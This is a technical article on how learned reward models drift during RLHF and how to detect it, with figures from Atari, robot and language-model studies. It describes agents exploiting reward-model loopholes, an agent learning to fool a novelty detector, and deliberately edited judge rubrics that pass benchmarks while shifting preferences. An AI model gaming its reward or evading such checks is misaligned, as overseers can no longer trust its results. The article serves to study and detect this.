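In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a dangerous underground maze. The labeller punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Punishing deaths is reasonable if the labeller wants a careful player, and the game score would then be the wrong standard. But a player that hardly acts is of little use. The labeller was probably trying to guide the agent with intermediate rewards and penalties, which is easy to get wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found that people also favoured clips of the agent exploring in certain directions, and that this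 trapped it in repetitive behaviour instead of helping it explore.

Accidental mistakes mattered less. The people in these experiments mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and errors at similar rates in synthetic labels had only a minor effect in most games. Random errors tend to weaken a preference without reversing it. If people prefer clip A 80% of the time and 10% of their answers are flipped, they still choose A 74% of the time.

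Errors at this rate significantly reduced the score in Montezuma's Revenge, which was again the exception. Rewards are rare in this game, so many pairs contain none and relatively few labels are informative. This may be why it was more sensitive to mistakes.

Tien and colleagues found that noise did more damage in their robot tasks than in the Atari experiments. In one experiment, a synthetic teacher that erred mostly on close pairs mislabeled less than 3% of the comparisons, but the agents still did much worse. One possible reason is that all of these labels came before the agent trained, while in the Atari experiments new labels kept arriving and could correct some of the damage.

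Errors that all point the same way are more dangerous. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a shift in the state of the people labelling that affects many of their answers in the same way. If the reward model absorbs a shift of Δr in the difference between two responses, an ideal policy changes the odds of producing one instead of the other by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

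where λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original policy. Suppose Δr is 0.1 and λ is 0.05. A shift of 0.1 moves an even preference only to 52.5%, which would be hard to notice in the labels, but it multiplies the odds by 7.4. Real training may change them less, since it rarely reaches the ideal policy.

Labels can also be accurate at first and become wrong later because people change their minds. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) addresses this by giving older labels less weight. If the weight falls by 10% each week, a label counts for about 35% of its original weight after ten weeks. This makes sense if people now want something else, but otherwise it underweights useful evidence, perhaps the only evidence about behaviour the agent no longer shows.

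Finally, the reward model can learn the wrong goal even when people answer honestly and consistently. The formula assumes that their choices depend only on each clip's summed reward, but Knox and colleagues found that they depend on more than that.

### When the agent is at fault

A sound reward model doesn't guarantee a good agent. For example, Tien and colleagues trained two reward models for the running robot HalfCheetah, one on 780 comparisons and the other on 52,326, then compared each resulting agent with an expert trained on the true reward.

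| Number of comparisons | True return: new agent | True return: expert | Predicted return: new agent | Predicted return: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,627 | 3,447 | 1,608 | 1,101 |
| 52,326 | 1,237 | 3,447 | 191 | 816 |

Both new agents earned less than half of the expert's true return. With few labels, the reward model wrongly scored the new agent above the expert. With many labels, it correctly scored the expert much higher, but reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that scored as high. Longer training or better settings might have solved the problem with many labels, but with few labels they would only have helped the agent maximise the wrong reward.

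Poor exploration can have the same effect. Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye when the agent learned from preferences without human demonstrations. Both games are very hard to explore even for an agent that receives the true score. An agent that fails to explore can also leave the reward model without useful training data, because people get no clips of anything valuable to label.

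An agent may also earn plenty of reward in training but learn the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels. The agent can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward is correct, and the mistake appears only when the coin is somewhere else.

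Damage from an earlier reward model can persist too. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round of training from the previous round's policy, the policy that had exploited the early reward models did not recover, and its average reward from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to the policy losing variety after such long training. Policies that started afresh each round, with the same mixture of old and new labels, kept improving.

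## Checks computed from labels and from the reward model itself

The most reliable way to notice drift is to compare the reward model's rankings with a person's, but every comparison requires a new label. Training programs therefore start with signals computed from existing labels or from the reward model alone, though each signal misses some kinds of failure.

### Validation loss

The most common check is to hold back some of the labels, train on the rest, and compare the loss on the two groups. A much higher loss on the held-back labels means that the reward model has memorised its training pairs. Christiano and colleagues hold back a fraction 1/e of the labels (about 37%) for each member of their ensemble, or about 258 labels when there are 700.

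They also use this comparison to control training. A penalty on large network weights, called L2 regularisation, makes memorising harder, and the program adjusts this penalty, aiming for a validation loss 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. In the version Ibarz and colleagues describe, the penalty grows by 0.1% per training step while the validation loss is more than 50% above the training loss, and shrinks while it is less than 10% above. At that rate, the penalty can double in about 700 steps.

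The program is built to produce a ratio of about 1.3, so that value is not evidence of a good reward model. A penalty that keeps growing, or a ratio that stays above 1.5 anyway, is a better sign of a problem.

The training and validation answers also come from the same collection of pairs. If no clip in that collection shows the agent winning a point at Pong, the validation loss doesn't measure how the reward model ranks winning shots. The loss also stays low under causal confusion, because the wrong feature predicts the validation answers about as well as the right one. If the person labelling always overlooks the same detail, the validation answers contain the same mistake as the training answers.

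### The loss that ties make unavoidable

To judge whether a loss is high, researchers need to know how low it could be. The loss for a definite answer can approach zero, but the best prediction for a tie is even odds, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If 40% of the answers are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277.

The assumption that 10% of answers are random raises this floor. It caps every predicted probability at 0.95, so even a perfectly predicted definite answer has a loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.051. The floor becomes 0.277 + 0.6 × 0.051, or about 0.308.

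The floor also changes as new labels arrive. If the share of ties rises from 20% to 40%, the plain floor doubles from 0.139 to 0.277. The loss can then rise a lot even though the reward model fits as well as before, so it makes sense to plot the loss and the floor together.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the training loss with the plain floor for their Atari games. The loss stayed fairly close to the floor in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, Qbert and Seaquest it was 50% to 100% above the floor. In Enduro it was more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play well.

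Enduro awards points continuously, at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The synthetic teacher then labels one as better instead of marking a tie. The reward model failed to predict many of these labels, but it learned about important events such as crashes, which lose the player a lot of points. Its predicted rewards were highly correlated with the game score.

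The ratio may also make Enduro look worse than it was. When ties are rare, the plain floor is close to zero, so a small excess over it becomes a large multiple. With 2.4% ties, for example, the cap of 0.95 alone would give a perfect reward model a loss four times the plain floor. The difference between the loss and the floor is a safer measure than the ratio.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a reliable reward model either. The loss was near its minimum in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but these were two of the three games in which a new agent exploited the finished reward model after the researchers froze it.

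With human labels, nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go. If people pick the better clip only 80% of the time on some kind of pair, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.500 on those pairs. A high loss may therefore be due to hard comparisons rather than a bad reward model.

### Why accuracy on chosen pairs misleads

Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss because it is the share of definite answers that the reward model predicts correctly. But it depends on which pairs are tested. When a program selects pairs that its reward model is uncertain about, it collects answers on those the model is most likely to get wrong.

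Suppose a pool contains 200 hard pairs, on which the reward model is right 55% of the time, and 800 easy pairs, on which it is right 95% of the time. Its accuracy over the whole pool is 87%. If 80% of the questions come from the hard pairs, its expected accuracy on the answers is 63%. This second figure may barely change as the reward model improves, because the program keeps selecting pairs on which the model is still uncertain.

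Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to correct this by giving each answer a weight. Suppose the program picks M pairs, one after another, from a pool of N. If q is the probability with which it picked the m-th pair, that pair's weight is

$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q}-1\right)$$

When the program picks at random, every weight is 1. In the example, with 100 questions, the first pair gets a weight of 0.32 if it is hard and 3.70 if it is easy. The weighted accuracy is 87% on average. This estimate is less precise than one from a random sample because a few easy pairs have such large weights. Here, 100 weighted answers give roughly the same precision as 70 random ones.

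The correction works only if every pair in the pool has some chance of being selected. Many selection rules take only the highest-scoring pairs, so the others have zero probability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or picking pairs at random a small part of the time.

If the program never asks about some pairs, the weighted error rate leaves out all the errors on them. For example, if the program never asks about 30% of the pool and the reward model is wrong on 20% of those pairs, the estimate is 6 percentage points too low. DUO discards every pair on which its three reward models score the same clip higher, so reweighting its answers could not reveal the mistakes that all three share.

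Reweighting also doesn't make training answers suitable for a test. A reward model fits the answers it trained on better than new ones, so its error on them looks too small. Choosing hard pairs has the opposite effect and makes the error look too large. Farquhar and colleagues found that these biases partly cancelled when they trained neural networks to classify images, and that removing the selection bias during training gave similar or slightly worse networks. They recommend reweighting when testing a finished model, because it takes little extra work and usually helps.

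Choosing which pairs to test on can reduce the number of labels needed. *Active Testing* (2021) develops selection rules for this and reports much more precise estimates from fewer labels. In theory, the best rule picks each pair with a probability proportional to the model's loss on it, but that loss isn't known in advance. Ensemble disagreement could stand in for the loss, but it was only weakly related to error in Gleave and Irving's language-model experiments. For most projects, a random audit set is simpler and less prone to mistakes.

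### How large an audit set has to be

An audit set for drift should consist of random pairs from the agent's current behaviour, and nobody should train on the answers. If the measured accuracy is p on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 200 fresh pairs and about 12 with 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

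Detecting drift means comparing two measurements, both of which are uncertain. With 200 new pairs each time, the margin of error for the difference is about 8.5 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% four times out of five takes about 1,250 pairs per measurement. At 3 to 5 seconds per pair, 200 answers take 10 to 17 minutes, which is practical in a long project but would use more than a quarter of a 700-label budget.

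A plan that needs fewer labels is to add some random pairs to every batch. With 50 per session, four sessions together give the 6-point margin, but the average then covers several versions of the policy and reacts slowly to sudden drift. Even so, 50 pairs would probably be enough to show a fall in accuracy from 75% to 45%.

### Re-scoring a fixed set

Retraining can change how the reward model ranks old behaviour. To detect this kind of drift, the program can keep a fixed set of labelled pairs and score them again with each new version of the model. This needs no new labels.

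Testing both versions on the same pairs is also more precise than comparing two separate audits, because only the pairs that the two versions rank differently affect the result. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time.

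A fixed set can reveal changes only for the behaviour it contains. A set of general questions, for example, would have given little warning of the reversed rankings in Puri and Prakash's experiment with harmful advice. For a robot, the set should include falls, collisions and other behaviour the robot no longer shows, since new labels are unlikely to cover it.

The opposite problem is that the fixed set gets out of date. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a reward model may become miscalibrated as the policy improves and its responses change. It recommends collecting and labelling new data from time to time, because accuracy on fixed comparisons may not predict how well the reward model works in training. A project therefore needs fresh audits to check the reward model on new behaviour, as well as the fixed set to check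 it on old behaviour.

### Watching scores and disagreement

The program can also monitor the predicted rewards for the agent's current clips, which requires no labels. But training is supposed to raise these rewards, so a rising average could mean that the agent is improving or that it is exploiting the reward model.

Rescaling rewards against the labelled clips can show when the agent's current behaviour scores unusually high. Ibarz and colleagues rescale the rewards every 100,000 agent steps so that the labelled clips have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A current clip with an average reward of 0.15 per step is then three standard deviations above the labelled mean, so people should probably look at it. If the program rescaled over the agent's latest behaviour instead, the average reward for that behaviour would always be zero, and a rise above the labelled clips would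 no longer show.

Another check is to measure how much the reward models in an ensemble disagree. If disagreement grows on current clips, the agent has probably reached behaviour whose reward the labels don't determine. Low disagreement may only mean that the models have all learned the same mistake.

For language models, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses inside the reward model. They train it to compress each response into a short list of numbers, z, that keeps what predicts people's preferences and drops as much of the rest as possible. They then calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers over responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a new response is:

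$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance, D, works like a count of standard deviations but allows for correlations between the numbers. If the original responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, D² follows a known distribution, so the program can flag any response farther out than 99% of the originals would be. With two numbers per response, the limit is a distance of about 3.03. The share of flagged responses should start near 1%, and a rise above that serves as the alarm.

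In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, while normal responses from the trained models stayed close to the original responses. However, GPT-4 decided which responses counted as exploitation, so the result shows agreement with another model's judgement. The alarm also measures distance from the original responses, which a language model could increase by learning something new and useful. A bad response won't stand out if the reward model's compression discards the detail that makes it bad.

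Miao and colleagues also propose penalising the language model for this distance during training. That may reduce exploitation, but the distance then becomes a less reliable warning sign, because the language model is trained to keep it low. In robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, the agent learned to exploit a network meant to detect unfamiliar behaviour.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another way to interpret a rising score. A program changes a response's formatting but not its content, then damages the content, and compares how much each change affects the score. If the effect of formatting keeps growing, the recent gains probably don't reflect better responses. The survey describes monitoring one known weakness at a time, such as length or formatting, as unsustainable, because the agent can start exploiting another.

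### Measuring the distance between reward functions

When the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly. The usual alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does, which takes a lot of computation and can mislead. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A either way, so the reward looks correct until something blocks the route to A and the agent heads for C instead of B.

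*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that involves no training. It must be unaffected by differences that can't change the best policy, such as constant offsets, scale and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with high Φ, but the bonus is subtracted when it leaves, so the order of its options stays the same.

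EPIC first removes any shaping and offset by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′, and the two effects cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves, which removes the effect of scale:

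$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task where a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using moves by a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They also trained new agents on each reward, with nine runs per task, and tested some with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

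| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original wall | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
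| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return, even with the moved wall. The distance also closely tracked the agents' regret at intermediate checkpoints. The two rewards learned from demonstrations are particularly relevant to drift because new agents trained on the finished rewards failed, although the agents that trained alongside them did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Watching the original agents would therefore have given no warning.

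Mirage is a reward function designed to break the method. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random policy and the expert rarely go there, so the distance between Mirage and the true reward was close to zero on their moves, but agents trained on Mirage did terribly. The method can't detect an exploit that is missing from the moves it tests, so only the mixture, which often gets past the wall and then wanders, exposed the fault.

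EPIC's guarantee limits the regret from training on the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. With γ at 0.99 and the other values at their most favourable, a distance of 0.069 allows a regret of up to 110 for rewards of typical size 1, although a reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 100. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is "sound", so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that the environment allows.

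Part of the problem is that EPIC's random draws pair states that can't follow each other, such as a robot on one side of a room one moment and on the other side the next. Gleave and colleagues allow these moves because they might be possible in a different environment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward model was never trained on them, so its values for them are inaccurate.

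Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with, but EPIC can still measure how much a reward model has changed between two checkpoints. A sudden jump is worth investigating, though the distance can't show which version is closer to what people want. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models trained by different methods or on different data, since a large group that agrees is more likely to be right. This is a form of ensemble agreement with more varied models, and it fails if they all make the same mistake.

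### Edits that should not change the ranking

Another test changes responses in ways that shouldn't matter and checks whether the reward model still ranks them the same way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applied this test to reward models for language models, starting from pairs of responses that these reward models ranked correctly. In one version, a program found the words that most influenced the scores, and GPT-4o rephrased them without changing the meaning. The program repeated these steps up to 15 times, stopping once the ranking flipped. In another version, the program added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

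The table gives results on a set of 2,312 human comparisons about harmlessness.

| Reward model | Accuracy before edits | Correct rankings flipped by rephrasing | Correct rankings flipped by added notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for weaknesses, so ordinary rephrasing would flip fewer rankings. Beaver was barely better than guessing to begin with, and many of its correct rankings may have rested on small score differences. The added notes are also a debatable test, because a reader could reasonably trust a response less if it ended with a warning that it might be harmful. Still, reinforcement learning also searches for whatever raises the score, so an agent could find some of the same weaknesses.

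*reWordBench* (2025) applied 28 kinds of less targeted edits to a standard benchmark and also found substantial drops in accuracy, for small and large reward models alike. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 kinds of edits. So a project that picked its reward model by benchmark accuracy alone could easily pick one that becomes much less accurate when the text is edited.

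*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tried to detect flipped rankings from the network's internal activity. It used a sparse autoencoder, which converts this activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive. On rephrased pairs with the Skywork Llama model, a classifier using these features was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. When Claude did the rephrasing instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the classifier had partly learned GPT-4o's style. The paper suggests monitoring these features during reinforcement learning but does not test this.

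Researchers could run a similar test on clips by changing the colour of the floor or starting both clips a few frames later. The test would need no new labels, as long as everyone agrees that the change is irrelevant. But passing would show only that the reward model ignores that change. A model that wrongly rewards moving a spoon behind a person's head would probably still pass the floor-colour test, because it would make the same mistake whatever the colour.

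### When a judge still passes its benchmark

Many language-model projects replace some or all of the human labels with answers from a judge, another language model that follows written criteria called a rubric. Developers edit the rubric, leaving the judge's weights unchanged, and check that the judge still agrees with people on a benchmark. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show that this check can miss large changes in the judge's preferences outside the benchmark. They call this problem rubric-induced preference drift.

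Researchers searched for natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric that kept benchmark accuracy about the same but made the judge less accurate on a second set of comparisons. In the worst case, for harmlessness, benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% while accuracy on the second set fell from 82.6% to 54.7%. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points. In blind comparisons, human and automated reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so reading the rubrics would not have revealed the problem.

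The researchers produced these large shifts deliberately. When they optimised a rubric only for the benchmark, the score of the Qwen judge used in the search usually fell by a few points on the other set, and in one case it rose. Such shifts could therefore also happen by accident, but they would probably be smaller.

The effect carried over to language models trained on the altered judge's labels. In every reported comparison, they won only 24% to 43% of the time against models trained on the original judge's labels, with a third language model picking the winner. This happened even on questions like those in the benchmark, where the altered judge's accuracy had held up. Two judges can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, and training can amplify mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of answer.

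Voting among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points, because the same rubric led all three to make similar errors. Requiring good results on a second benchmark worked better for helpfulness, but it recovered none of the 27.9-point loss in the worst harmlessness case.

Instructions to human labellers are also a kind of rubric. In the 2017 experiments, asking people to prefer an upright robot changed what the Ant robot learned, in that case for the better. After any change to the instructions, a random sample of comparisons from the agent's current behaviour needs checking, because the new labels will cover that behaviour.

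## Checks against independent judgement while the agent trains

Drift is visible when an agent's predicted return keeps rising but an independent measure of its behaviour levels off or falls. That measure can be the score in a benchmark game, people's judgements of new clips, or another reward model, as long as the agent doesn't train on it.

The table below uses invented figures for six checkpoints of one training run. The independent score might be an average rating from people who watch whole episodes.

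| Checkpoint | Predicted return | Independent score | Correlation over the last three checkpoints | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 24 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 65 | 26 | 0.96 | 13 |
| 5 | 80 | 25 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 6 | 95 | 17 | −0.91 | 61 |

Someone who saw only the predicted return would keep checkpoint 6, although the independent score peaks at checkpoint 4.

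The last two columns follow *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models for legal reasoning. It tracks the correlation between predicted and true reward over a recent window of training, which should stay close to 1. It also tracks a regret gap:

$$RG_t = (P_t - P_0) - \alpha\,(T_t - T_0)$$

Here P is the smoothed predicted reward, T is the smoothed true reward, and α is the ratio of predicted to true reward early in training, which the paper estimates from the first 10% of training. In the table α is 2, so at checkpoint 5 the gap is 70 − 2 × 20 = 30.

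Both measures can be misleading. The correlation also falls when an agent has reached the highest possible score, because the only variation left in the independent measure is noise. The regret gap is reliable only if the reward model was sound at the start of training, which isn't true if the model learned the wrong feature from its first labels.

### Learned and true reward on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues used the game score, which their Atari agents never saw, as an independent measure. After training, they froze the agent and the reward model for each of nine games and let the agent play. They plotted the learned reward for each stretch of play against the points the agent earned in it. Some plots used stretches of 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip (about 1.7 seconds), and others used 1,000 steps (just over a minute). If the learned reward matched the score perfectly except for scale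 and offset, the dots would all lie on a straight line.

With synthetic labels, the learned reward matched the score reasonably well in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. With human labels, the results varied more, though the match was good in Enduro. In Qbert, the reward model did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two over 25 steps, but this made little difference over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward did not match the score, partly because the labeller wanted something else from the agent.

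Longer stretches hide timing errors. If the model gives a reward half a second early, a 25-step stretch may include the reward but not the event that earned it, while a 1,000-step stretch will usually include both. An agent can still exploit the error. For example, a model that gives a reward just before a player picks up a key might also reward a player who repeatedly walks up to the key and turns back. Ibarz and colleagues think this kind of imprecision made the learned reward exploitable in some games.

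Comparisons also give little information about the size of a reward. If one clip earned 10 points, the synthetic teacher gives the same answer whether the other earned 11 or 100. The reward model can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only if other pairs happen to link them.

These plots cover only play by an agent that had trained alongside the reward model, and for synthetic labels the researchers used the most successful run. The plots can't show a loophole that this agent never found.

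### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

To look for such loopholes, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although training should have been easier with rewards that no longer changed. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because it exploited loopholes in the reward model. In those games, the predicted return rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

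A reward model could still fail after matching the score well in the plots. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic labels had tracked the score well on the original agent's play.

The original agents may have found loopholes too, but labelling continued while they trained. Once an agent began to exploit a loophole, some of its clips entered the random sample, and the synthetic teacher marked them as worse than clips that earned points. The reward model learned from these answers, and its corrected predictions updated the rewards in the agent's stored experience. In some of these runs, the score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But the researchers found persistent exploitation only when labelling had stopped.

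How quickly this works depends on how common the exploit is. The full schedule spread 6,300 labels over 50 million steps, which works out at roughly 50 pairs per 100,000 steps at the start and 5 at the end. Near the end, an exploit that took up a tenth of the agent's play would appear in about one clip every 100,000 steps, and one that took up a hundredth would appear in about one clip every million steps. People also answered in batches about six hours apart, and the agent took some 1.2 million steps between batches.

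The evidence is also limited to nine Atari games, and the published curves show one run for each of the three failures. The labels in this test were synthetic and based on the game score, so they penalised any exploit that lost points. A person might have approved of some exploits, as people did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. The researchers also froze the reward model and started with a new agent at the same time, so the test doesn't show whether the original agents would have failed if they had continued without new labels.

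### Relearning tests

McKinney and colleagues studied the effect of training a new agent on a finished reward model. They call this agent the relearner, and the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler. With the running robot, more practice gave better samplers but worse relearners, averaged over ten reward models for each amount of practice and five relearners per reward model. Anyone who measured only the sampler's true return would have concluded that the reward model was improving.

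A simpler task shows how this can happen. The environment has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The sampler soon learns to stay there, so few labelled clips show the outer room. The network's rewards for the outer room are largely arbitrary, and some are higher than any reward in the inner room. The sampler seldom goes far enough to find these higher rewards, but a relearner may go straight to them.

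With a single reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, the relearner did at least as well as its sampler in all 20 runs. The samplers performed about the same either way.

Averaging helps because false peaks in different models rarely coincide. Suppose the outer room has 100 states, and each model's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate is then about 2.5 on average for one model, but only about 1.1 for the mean of five. If the inner room's reward is 2 points higher than the outer room's, a single model will usually have a false peak in the outer room that exceeds the inner room's reward, while the average usually won't. Real ensemble members share some errors, so the benefit should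 be smaller.

If a reward model fails a relearning test, a project that needs only the agent it has already trained, in the same environment, can keep the agent and discard the reward model. The failure is more serious if someone wants to reuse the reward model with a larger network or a better learning algorithm. McKinney and colleagues tested only simple tasks and are unsure whether the Atari failures have the same cause. The test also requires an extra training run, and somebody still has to judge how well the new agent does.

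### Two reward models from separate halves of the labels

Most projects have no true score, so they need a substitute. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic split their human comparisons of chatbot responses in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the chatbot on one model's rewards and used the other only to score the results.

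The two scores agreed closely at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the model used for training giving the higher score. Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that the scores diverged less when the reward models were larger.

This check can detect only some errors. Let r be the true value of a response, c an error that both models share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors that come from each model's own labels and training:

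$$\hat r_1 = r + c + e_1 \qquad\qquad \hat r_2 = r + c + e_2$$

Training on the first model favours responses with a high r, a high c or a high e₁. But c cancels out of the difference between the two models' scores, which is e₁ − e₂. In Tien and colleagues' feeding-robot experiments, for example, two models each trained on half of the labels would probably both have learned to reward moving the spoon behind the person's head. Bai and colleagues also warn that the two models may fail in the same way. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound, but disagreement is a good reason to look at the agent's behaviour.

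Splitting the labels also leaves each model with half as many, which is a smaller problem for a company with 100,000 comparisons than for a robotics project with 700.

### A stronger model as the reference

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied over-optimisation, in which further training on an imperfect reward makes the true result worse. To measure its whole course, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

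They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. These formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

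The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With a larger β, the peak comes at a smaller d.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the gold score is βd\*. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is slower than the best-of-n decline but eventually cancels the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results for n up to 60,000.

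Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than guessing, and training on the same data four times didn't help. A penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so no single KL value can be used as a warning threshold for both.

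The true score can rise more slowly than the predicted score even without drift. Suppose the predicted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing responses with a high predicted reward then selects for noise as much as for quality, so each gain of 2 points in predicted reward brings only 1 point of true reward. The true reward never falls in this example, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, a decline needs another explanation. They think the main one is that the policy has moved away from the kind of responses the proxy learned from.

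They also use the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final gold score should rise by βd ln k. At the distance where a single round peaks, two rounds would therefore raise the best score by 69%. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, which nobody had tested at the time. Wolf and colleagues' later experiment with repeated labelling doesn't confirm the size of the gain.

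*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve, originally used for reinforcement learning, also fits DPO and similar methods. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the decline can begin before such a method finishes its first pass through the training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the position of the peak must depend on the number of comparisons. A stopping point that worked with one dataset may therefore be too late with a smaller one.

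Like a second reward model, a reference model used as a practical check may share the proxy's errors, particularly if it and the proxy started from similar language models. Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A developer with a better reward model will be tempted to train the agent on it, after which it is no longer independent.

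### Asking people about fresh behaviour

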